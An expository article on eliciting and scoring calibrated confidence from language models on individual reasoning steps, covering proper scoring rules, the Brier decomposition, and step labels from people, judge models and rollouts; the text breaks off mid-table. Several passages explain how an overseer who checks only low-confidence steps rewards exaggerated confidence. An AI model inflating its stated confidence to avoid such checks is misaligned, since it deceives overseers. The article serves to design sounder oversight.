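# Eliciting and scoring calibrated confidence from AI models on individual steps

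## What it means for confidence in a step to be calibrated

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, usually work through a long task in steps. A step is a piece of the work that can be judged on its own, such as an inference, a factual claim, a line of algebra, or an action like sending an email. The steps a model takes on one task make up a trajectory. After each step, the model can state how likely the step is to be right. Its confidence is calibrated if steps given a certain probability turn out right about that often, so about 90% of the steps it rates at 90% should be right. An overseer, the person or program that checks the model's work, can then use the stated probabilities to decide which steps to examine more closely.

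### Why an overseer asks about every step

Most tests of AI reasoning grade only the final answer, which is easy to do automatically, but bad work can end in a right answer. For example, striking out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate one of six kinds of fault they found behind a small model's correct answers to mathematics problems. The model's training had rewarded only final results. The most common fault, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In another 21 cases, the right expression appeared after some confused lines without being derived. Mang and colleagues call these miracle steps and suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers.

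It is hard to say how often a solution with the right answer contains a wrong step. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to look for the first faulty step in solutions by four small models, on problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Of the 2,052 solutions with the right answer, 231 (about 11%) contained a wrong step. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) puts the share at 50–69% for three similar models, counting every right answer whose reasoning fell below a threshold on a quality score. The difference probably comes more from how flaws were defined than from the models. Stronger models have this problem less often, but they still have it. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model had rested on bad reasoning,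 and found the same fault in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025.

A model may be able to recognise a bad step when asked about it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on proofs that a program can check line by line. Models often used inferences in their proofs that they rejected as invalid when shown them in isolation.

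Checking also takes time, and it matters what the reviewer spends that time checking. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewed drafts containing deliberately planted wrong figures. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line showing that the figure was wrong, it corrected the figure. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it never looked at such a line.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out which steps to check when calibrated scores take little effort to get and thorough checks take a lot. Suppose the loss is 1 for a check, 10 for accepting a wrong step and 4 for rejecting a right one. If a step has probability p of being right, the average loss is 10(1 − p) for accepting it unchecked and 4p for rejecting it unchecked. The policy that minimizes average loss is to accept steps above 0.9, reject those below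 0.25 and check the rest. An overseer who can't discard steps would check the weakest ones first. Either policy needs accurate scores. If steps scored 0.95 are right only 60% of the time, accepting one has an average loss of 4, instead of the 0.5 expected from the score.

An overseer needs more than a probability. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that two steps with the same chance of failure can call for different treatment. For example, an agent can easily undo opening the wrong file, but not emailing the wrong person.

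### Three meanings of "confidence at step k"

The phrase can refer to three different probabilities, and researchers don't always say which one they have in mind.

Step confidence is the probability that step k is valid, given that the steps before it are. On-track confidence is the probability that every step up to and including k is valid. Theron's prompt asks for both, as two percentages at the end of each step. The success forecast is the probability, stated at step k, that the task will succeed. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) defines its target as the chance of eventual success given everything that has happened so far. One could estimate that chance by restarting the model many times from the same point and counting how often it succeeds. A good success forecast may drop after a harmful action and recover after a useful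 discovery. On-track confidence should not recover after a drop unless later evidence changes the model's view of its earlier steps.

Suppose a model solves a word problem in three steps, with confidence 0.9 in each, and that one faulty solution in nine still ends in the right answer, roughly the rate in Theron's data.

| | Step 1: set up the equation | Step 2: solve it | Step 3: convert the units |
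|---|---|---|---|
| Step confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| On-track confidence | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Success forecast | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On-track confidence is the running product of the step confidences, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and then to 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. The success forecast adds the lucky cases, which gives 0.729 + 0.271/9 ≈ 0.76. The forecast is 0.76 from step 1 because it already accounts for the risks in steps 2 and 3, and nothing in this example happens later to change it. It therefore starts below on-track confidence and ends above it. If the three steps were only the opening of a longer solution, the forecast could be far lower. For example, if the model completed the rest correctly half the time from a valid opening and one time in twenty from a faulty one, the forecast would be about 0.38.

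Step confidences can be multiplied only because each is conditional on the earlier steps. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample for a looser reading, in which a step's confidence is the chance that it is right, whatever came before. In their example, two steps depend on one toss of a fair coin and each is right half the time, so the product is 0.25. The chance that both are right is 0.5 if heads makes both right, but 0 if heads makes one right and tails the other. On this looser reading, three steps at 0.9 only place the on-track probability somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9.

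Models don't do this arithmetic reliably. In Theron's experiment, the average on-track figure at the first wrong step was within half a point of the average step confidence for all four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four, the on-track figure was about 9 points higher than the product of the step confidences.

Researchers can also confuse the probability that a step is correct with the probability that the final answer is correct. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) derived a confidence for each step from the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, and compared it with the correctness of the final answer. The average gap between the two grew from 0.19 at the first step to 0.31 at the eighth. Zhao acknowledges that the gap concerns the final answer, since labels for individual steps were not available. It would be misleading as evidence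 about the steps themselves, because a valid step counts as a failure whenever a later error makes the final answer wrong.

The distinction applies even when a model gives only two confidence estimates per task. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method in which the model estimates its chance of solving the problem before reasoning, then estimates the chance that the answer it reached is right.

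### Calibration and discrimination

Calibrated probabilities can still be useless. Suppose three forecasters each assign a probability to every one of twenty steps. Fourteen of the steps are valid, nine among the first ten and five among the last ten.

| Forecaster | Report on steps 1–10 | Report on steps 11–20 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Base rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
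| Inflated | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

The base-rate forecaster reports 70%, the overall share of valid steps, for every step. This is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of those steps are valid, but it doesn't show which steps to check. An overseer with time for ten checks would have to choose at random and would find three of the six errors on average. With the informed forecaster's numbers, the same overseer would check steps 11–20 and find five. A forecaster's ability to separate right steps from wrong ones is called discrimination. The inflated forecaster discriminates equally well because it ranks the steps in the same order as the informed forecaster. But an overseer who accepted every step above 0.9 would check nothing if given the inflated numbers.

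Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far the numbers are off. One sorts the N reports into bins by size, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of steps in it that were right:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of reports in bin m. With a separate bin for each report, the inflated forecaster's gaps are 0.09 and 0.45, which average to 0.27. The choice of bins matters in real data, and Lin and colleagues warn that it can change which of two methods comes out ahead.

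AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen valid step has higher confidence than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting half. The example has 14 × 6 = 84 pairs of valid and invalid steps. The informed forecaster gives the valid step higher confidence in 45 pairs and equal confidence in 34, so AUROC is (45 + 17)/84 ≈ 0.74. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. As Raghu and colleagues note, AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the order, so it cannot detect inflated confidence, and ECE can be zero without any discrimination. An evaluation therefore needs to measure both discrimination and calibration.

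In practice, confidence scores can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) compared several sources of confidence in a model's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36, so it ranked the answers fairly well but was much too high. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state had an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of 0.10, so its confidence was fairly close to the actual accuracy on average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

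Theron's four models did poorly on both counts. Their mean confidence in the first wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, AUROC for step confidence ranged from 0.50 to 0.55. Position alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, mostly because Theron labelled every step after the first error as off track, which puts those labels late in the solution.

### From weather forecasts to language models

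The practice of grading probabilities developed in meteorology. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because people couldn't agree on how to measure a good forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. It is one of a family of scoring rules that reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they actually believe. In 1965 the National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that weather forecasters could state such probabilities reliably.

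Unlike weather forecasters, political forecasters don't get similar questions every day or learn the answers by the next. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions, and the organisers graded them with Brier scores. The winning team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and named the top 2% each year "superforecasters". About 70% of these kept their place the next year, so luck can't explain most of their success. In an earlier tournament, from 1987 to 2003, Tetlock had split experts' scores into calibration and discrimination. Simple algorithms beat all of the experts in that tournament.

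Work on language models that state their own confidence dates from around 2022, and its early results describe models that have since been replaced. According to Lin and colleagues' survey, Kadavath and colleagues found that year that sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt had a suitable form, and that the models could judge their own claims to some degree. Also in 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues taught a model to express its uncertainty in words. Neither result concerned the individual steps of a long task.

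The older forecasting tradition assumes that forecasters want a good score, as meteorologists and tournament volunteers generally do, and its methods help them learn how to get one. A language model's training may have pushed it toward something else. Damani and colleagues observe that the usual reward for reasoning models is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-grounded answer, which encourages confident guessing. Other kinds of training can favour answers that merely sound sure. Anyone who wants to rely on step confidence therefore has to ask which forecasting methods still work when the forecaster was trained for something other than a good forecasting score.

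## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A forecaster who only wants a good score may misstate a probability if the scoring formula rewards it. Brier described this problem among weather forecasters, who often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to analyse the weather, so they could end up forecasting something they didn't expect. Many formulas, including Brier's own, remove this incentive when forecasts are stated as probabilities.

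### Proper and improper rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability q and an outcome y into a number. For a reasoning step, y is 1 if the step is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number can be a reward or a loss, and flipping its sign converts one into the other. Suppose the forecaster thinks the step has probability p of being right. A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968, and the general idea to 1952 or earlier, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).

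The Brier score is (y − q)². With probability p the step is right and the loss is (1 − q)². Otherwise the loss is q². On average this comes to

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot control the second term. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. As a loss, it is −ln q for a right step and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected loss is again lowest at q = p.

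A third rule, the linear rule, rewards exaggerated confidence. It gives a score of q if the step is right and 1 − q if it is wrong. For a step with a 0.7 chance of being right, the expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. The same is true whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. The score equals 1 − |y − q|, where y is 1 if the step is right and 0 if it is wrong, so maximizing it is the same as minimizing absolute error. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) gives absolute error as an example of a loss that isn't proper.

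Expected losses for the 0.7 step under the three rules, with the linear rule written as 1 minus the payment, are:

| Report | Brier loss | Log loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2725 | 0.738 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.2725 | 0.935 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.3000 | infinite | 0.30 |

If a step has a 0.7 probability of being correct, reporting 0.95 instead of 0.7 raises the expected Brier loss by 0.0625 and the expected log loss by more than 50%, but lowers the expected linear loss. An overseer who graded a model's confidence with the linear rule would therefore reward it for claiming certainty.

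Brier's example shows that a proper rule doesn't reward unskilled forecasters for bold guesses. His original score adds the squared errors for rain and no rain, so it is twice the modern figure, and lower scores are better. It rained on three of his ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting the most common outcome, no rain, with certainty every time would have scored 0.60.

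Every strictly convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1 (one that bends upward everywhere) defines a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many. When the forecaster reports q, the rule takes the tangent to the curve at q. The score is the tangent's height at 1 if the step is right and its height at 0 if it is wrong. A forecaster who believes the step is right with probability p therefore expects a score equal to the tangent's height at p. Since the curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, the highest expected score is G(p), and only reporting q = p achieves it. The curve −x(1 − x) gives the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild conditions, every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events has this form, making rigorous a result that goes back to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971.

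Throughout, p is the forecaster's own probability, which may be wrong. A proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to report p honestly, but it doesn't make p accurate. A model that estimates 0.95 for the step whose true probability is 0.7 has no reason to report anything else, and will lose 0.2725 on average. Only its record over many steps will reveal the mistake.

### How much the choice of rule matters

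The Brier loss for a single report never exceeds 1, while the log loss has no upper limit. If a step turns out wrong, a model that gave it a 0.99 probability of being correct loses 0.98 under Brier and 4.6 under the log score. At 0.999, the losses are 0.998 and 6.9. One wrong report of exactly 1 makes the average log loss infinite, regardless of the other reports. Damani and colleagues show that using an unbounded score as a training reward can favour wrong answers.

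The choice between the Brier score and the log score affects how a model should round its confidence. Models usually write their confidence as a whole percentage, so they can't report 99.6%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *ConfTuner* that under a version of the Brier score for confidences written this way, the best choice is the nearest available level, here 100%. Under the log score, 99% would be better because 100% risks an infinite loss.

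Raghu and colleagues had Google's Gemma 4 31B state its chance of eventual success throughout a set of conversational tasks, and its answers clustered at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Its average log score was 5.66 worse than if it had given the overall success rate every time. After they recalibrated the numbers, its score was 0.008 better than that baseline, while AUROC moved by only 0.01. The Brier score can't produce a gap of 5.66, and the gap reflects a handful of stated values near certainty more than any general lack of knowledge.

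Popular proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten volunteers who had all forecast the same 21 world events, and found a rank correlation of 0.15 between the Brier and log scores. One volunteer came third under Brier but last under the log score, because of extreme forecasts that proved wrong. Ten people is a small sample, and researchers have often reported that the popular rules give similar rankings, but the result is a reason not to choose a rule simply because it is strictly proper.

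### Scores as averages over decision thresholds

One way to choose a scoring rule is by the decisions the probabilities will inform. An overseer might accept steps with stated probability above some threshold c and reject the rest. Suppose the loss is c for accepting a wrong step and 1 − c for rejecting a right one. For a step with true probability p of being right, the expected loss is c(1 − p) from accepting and (1 − c)p from rejecting. Accepting has the lower expected loss exactly when p is above c, so c is the best threshold for these losses. For example, if accepting a wrong step is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, c is 0.8.

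Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected proper scores with two-way decisions of this kind. In the form that Buja and colleagues give the result, every proper loss is a weighted sum of these decision costs over all thresholds:

loss(q, y) = ∫₀¹ cost_c(q, y) ω(c) dc

Here cost_c is what an overseer with threshold c loses by acting on the report q, and ω(c) is the weight given to that threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, with ω(c) = 2. The log score is severe near 0 and 1 because its weight, ω(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), rises from 4 at c = 0.5 to about 101 at c = 0.99.

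The sum also shows which overseers a false report harms. Suppose a model reports 0.95 for a step that has a 0.7 probability of being correct. Overseers with thresholds below 0.7 or above 0.95 act as they would have on an honest report. An overseer with a threshold c between 0.7 and 0.95 accepts a step they should have rejected, for an average loss of c − 0.7. Adding up these losses across thresholds with the Brier weight of 2 gives 0.0625, the same penalty as before.

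The overseer in Kiyani and colleagues' setting unintentionally uses a proper score. The losses were 10 for accepting a wrong step, 4 for rejecting a right one and 1 for a thorough check, which gave thresholds of 0.25 and 0.9. Putting a weight of 10 on the threshold 0.9, a weight of 4 on 0.25 and none elsewhere reproduces these losses exactly. When the honest probability is 0.7, reporting it leads to a check and a loss of 1, while reporting 0.95 leads to acceptance and an average loss of 3. But reports of 0.3 and 0.8 both lead to a check, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. A strictly proper score needs some weight in every interval of thresholds, no matter how short.

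Buja and colleagues' beta family offers a compromise between a few sharp thresholds and equal weight everywhere. Its weight function is

ω(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1)

With α = β = 1 this is half the Brier score, and with α = β = 0 it is the log score. Unequal values suit overseers for whom missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. For example, setting α = 2 and β = 1, and multiplying by 3 to make the largest loss 1, gives a loss of q³ for a wrong step and ½ − (3/2)q² + q³ for a right one. The loss is then 1 for full confidence in a wrong step but only 0.5 for zero confidence in a right one. For the 0.7 step, reporting 0.7 still minimizes the expected loss. Reporting 0.95 adds 0.081 and reporting 0.45 adds 0.050, whereas the Brier score would add 0.0625 in both cases.

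Whether α or β should be larger depends on what y = 1 means. If it means "right", an overseer worried about missed errors needs α to be larger than β. Raghu and colleagues include a score with α = 2 and β = 4 in their experiments, which penalizes doubt about tasks that succeed more than confidence in tasks that fail.

Merkle and Steyvers suggest fixing the ratio α/(α + β) first, since it acts as the threshold c, and then trying a few values for the sum α + β. In their data, the ratio mattered much more than the sum, at least for ratios between 0.2 and 0.8. Large sums concentrate the weight so much that the rule, though technically strict, can barely separate very different reports. With α = 30 and β = 90, always reporting 0.5 scores practically the same as always reporting 0.85.

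### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

An average score doesn't reveal why a forecaster did badly. The numbers may be on the wrong scale, they may fail to separate right steps from wrong ones, or the steps may simply be hard to call. Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three matching terms in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes it as

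Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Group the N reports by their value. Let group k have nₖ reports of probability Pₖ, of which a share oₖ turned out right, and let ō be the share right overall. Then

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − Pₖ)²
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The reliability term is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual success rates of the steps given those probabilities, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the spread of those success rates around the overall rate, and higher resolution lowers the loss. Uncertainty depends only on the steps.

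The three forecasters from the earlier example, who each rated the same twenty steps, come out as follows.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Inflated | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.275 |

The inflated forecaster has as much resolution as the informed one but scores worse than someone who gave the same number every time. Log loss ranks the three in the same order, with losses of 0.51, 0.61 and 1.00. Bröcker extended the decomposition to all proper scores in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008).

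Siegert gives a simpler reading of the terms. The reliability term is how much the score improves when each report is replaced with the success rate of its group. For the inflated forecaster, changing 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.50 lowers the Brier score from 0.275 to 0.17. Resolution is how much better these corrected reports score than the constant base rate. Relabelling can't help the base-rate forecaster, because its reports are all the same and would all be changed to the same number. Zhu and Ebert point out that, in general, statistical correction can repair reliability afterwards but can't improve resolution.

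ECE measures the same gaps as the reliability term, without squaring them, but leaves out resolution. That is why the base-rate forecaster could match the informed one's ECE of zero. If a developer judged models by ECE alone, a model that stated its average accuracy at every step could score perfectly. Brier made the same point in 1950, when he wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are.

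The decomposition can overstate resolution in small samples. If every report has a different value, each group contains one step, and its success rate is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, as if the forecaster had perfectly separated correct steps from incorrect ones. Binning the reports avoids this, but Siegert notes that the three terms may then no longer add up to the score. He also warns that the overall success rate is often too easy a benchmark. If early steps are usually right and late ones usually wrong, the success rate at each position is a fairer benchmark.

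### What the guarantee assumes

The derivations assume that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, points out that this rules out risk aversion. Suppose a forecaster is paid 1 minus the Brier loss and values money by its square root, so a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. For the 0.7 step, this forecaster's best report is about 0.65, which slightly lowers the expected payment but reduces the loss if the step is wrong. Incentives outside the score can have larger effects, for instance if a model gains something whenever an overseer accepts its steps.

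Even rescaling a score can change the incentive to report honest probabilities. Evaluators often divide the improvement over a base-rate forecast by the largest possible improvement, which gives what meteorologists call a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For skill scores based on the Brier score, Murphy found that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

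The guarantee also requires someone to observe the outcome. A weather forecast can be checked within a day, but a line of reasoning can't be scored until someone judges it. Raghu and colleagues prove that if unobserved outcomes count as failures, the best report is the probability that the task succeeds and the success is observed. If a task has a 0.8 chance of success and a quarter of successes go unobserved, the best report is 0.6.

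Finally, the model's reported probability must not affect whether anyone observes the outcome. Suppose an overseer checks only steps rated 0.9 or lower and records a loss of zero for the others. Honestly reporting 0.7 then has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, while reporting 0.95 has a loss of zero, so the scoring rule rewards exaggeration instead of honesty. It can also reward understatement if an overseer stops a task because the model's forecast is low, since nobody then observes the outcome that would have tested the forecast.

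## What a step's confidence is scored against

What counts as the outcome depends on which of the three kinds of confidence the model stated. Suppose a model solves a problem in six steps, makes its first mistake at step 4 and happens to reach the right answer anyway. Its probabilities then have these outcomes:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
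| Step confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| On-track confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Step confidence assumes that the earlier steps are valid, so it has no outcome after step 4. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that it can be unclear what would make a step correct after the first error, which is a practical reason to stop there too. Training data for process reward models, which score the steps of other models' solutions, therefore often gives only the position of the first error, which is enough to fill in the first two rows.

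Under the log score, grading step confidences this way is the same as grading a single forecast of where the first error will be. For example, a model with confidence 0.9 in every step implicitly gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 that the first error is at step 3. If it is, the model's log scores for the three steps add up to ln 0.081, or about −2.5.

### Labels from people, programs and other models

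Human labels can be used to score both step confidence and on-track confidence. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRM800K, a well-established dataset in which people marked each step of GPT-4's solutions as +1, 0 or −1. An evaluator who needs a yes or no has to decide how to treat the zeros. The main drawback of human labels is cost, but people also overlook errors, especially in work they could not have done themselves.

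A program can label steps that a model writes in a formal language, like the proofs in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tests, by checking whether each step follows from earlier ones. This is close to what step confidence means. The program can also keep labelling after an error, since a step may follow correctly from a false one. But it will accept a valid derivation from a misread problem, and most steps in ordinary prose can't be checked this way.

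Another model can judge steps in ordinary prose, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Theron's experiment. Liu and colleagues object that such judges are biased and inconsistent. ProcessBench can test them by giving them solutions to mathematics problems and asking them to find the first wrong step or declare the solution sound. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the olympiad-level part of the test, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from 2024, accepted 90.9% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones.

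A judge that misses errors makes an overconfident model look calibrated. If one step in ten is wrong and the judge catches 40% of the errors, with no false alarms, it will mark 96% of the steps correct. A model that always outputs a confidence of 0.96 will then appear perfectly calibrated, although only 90% of its steps are correct. Newer judges are much better at ranking steps. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge answering "is step k correct?" on ProcessBench had an AUROC of 0.972, against 0.954 for a dedicated process reward model.

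### Labels from rollouts

Researchers can avoid judging the step at all by letting a model finish the solution many times from that point. Each such continuation is a rollout, and a program compares its final answer with the known one. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the label for step t as

cₜ = correct rollouts from step t / all rollouts from step t

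If the same model continues in the same way, the share of rollouts that succeed is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the chance that a success forecast should match. With eight rollouts and a true chance of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as a hidden quantity that the rollouts only estimate.

Rollouts work less well as labels for whether the step itself is correct. *SCAN* (2025) describes a common rule that counts a step as correct if at least one rollout reaches the right answer. Suppose the continuing model recovers from a wrong step once in ten attempts. At least one of eight rollouts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57, so the wrong step will be labeled "correct" more often than not. If the step is correct but the problem is so hard that only one rollout in twenty succeeds, all eight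 will fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, and the correct step will usually be labeled "wrong".

Xie and colleagues measured how often such labels agree with people's judgements in PRM800K. Across the seven models used to generate rollouts, agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. Larger models were no better. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 66.5%. Some of the disagreement comes from rollouts in which the model corrects an earlier mistake. When Xie and colleagues used a second model to identify those rollouts and counted them as failures, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%, so about three labels in ten still differed from people's judgements.

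Other refinements have similar limits. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* uses binary search to find the first error with fewer rollouts. It starts at the middle step and moves to the second half if any rollout from there succeeds, so a single rollout that happens to recover from an earlier error makes the search miss it. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before any steps, so that a problem's difficulty doesn't lower a valid step's score. The result can exceed 1, so it is no longer a probability.

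Which label is better depends on its use. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on labels from different sources and tested them on two tasks. One was finding the first error in solutions from ProcessBench, scored by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. The other was picking the best of eight solutions to a problem.

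| Source of training labels | Solutions labelled | F1 for finding the first error | Accuracy of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two jobs. The differences in the last column are small, but the pattern makes sense because rollouts measure the chance of a right answer and people were marking errors. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. About 40% of solutions remained, and training on them worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. The filter is riskier for evaluation because the discarded solutions are probably the hard ones, so a model's confidence may look better calibrated on the rest than it is overall.

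When no step labels exist, Liu and colleagues compare a solution's steps with those in other solutions that reached the right answer, and treat shared steps as reliable. Typical overlap was about 0.8 for correct solutions and 0.4 for incorrect ones. But overlap measures how common a step is, so a valid step in an unusual solution would look like an error.

### One outcome for a whole sequence of forecasts

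The final result is often the easiest outcome to observe, and it is the right one for success forecasts. Raghu and colleagues use it to grade every forecast in a trajectory with what they call the Trajectory Proper Score:

TPS = Σₜ wₜ S(Fₜ, Y)

Here Fₜ is the success forecast at step t, Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and S is a strictly proper rule such as the log score, where higher values are better. The evaluator fixes the positive weights wₜ in advance. Raghu and colleagues mostly use weights that fall steadily from the first step to the last, because an early misjudgement can affect everything the agent does later. For a run of three steps, these weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

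All the terms depend on the same Y, but the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when its terms are dependent, so each step can be considered on its own. Given everything that has happened up to step t, the task has some chance qₜ of succeeding. Because S is strictly proper, any forecast other than qₜ has a worse expected score at that step, and changing the forecast at one step doesn't affect the score at another. With every weight positive, forecasting qₜ at every step is therefore the only way to get the best expected total.

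Scoring every step in a run against the same outcome limits how much evidence the run provides. An evaluator with 200 runs of 50 steps each has 10,000 forecasts but only 200 outcomes, and should compute error bars over runs rather than steps.

Other evaluators reduce the sequence to its mean, minimum or last value, then apply the Brier score to that number. Raghu and colleagues show with a two-step example that this can penalise honesty. The chance of success starts at 0.5, then moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. The table gives average Brier losses for an honest forecaster and two dishonest ones.

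| Reports | Score the mean | Score the minimum | Score the last | Score both steps equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Exaggerated end: 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inflated start: 1, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The best number to submit after the second step is 0.7 or 0.3. The honest forecaster's mean is 0.6 or 0.4 because the first report pulls it toward 0.5, and exaggerating the second report corrects this. Under the minimum, an honest 0.5 at the first step keeps the result at 0.5 even when confidence later rises to 0.7, whereas a false 1 never lowers the result. Scoring only the last report doesn't penalise honesty, but it doesn't reward it at the first step either. The last column is the only one where the honest forecaster has the lowest loss without a tie.

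The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour is fixed. Raghu and colleagues warn against using the score alone to reward the agent's actions, because the agent could then change which situations it has to forecast.

### What the score showed for Gemma

In Raghu and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 4 31B wrote a thought, an action and a probability of eventual success at every step. The tasks included yes-or-no questions that need a search (StrategyQA), questions that draw on multiple passages (HotpotQA), and customer-service conversations for airlines, shops and phone companies (Tau2-Bench). The table shows average log scores for runs that finished. The base-rate column shows the score for always stating the overall success rate.

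| Benchmark | Finished runs | Success rate | As stated | Recalibrated | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
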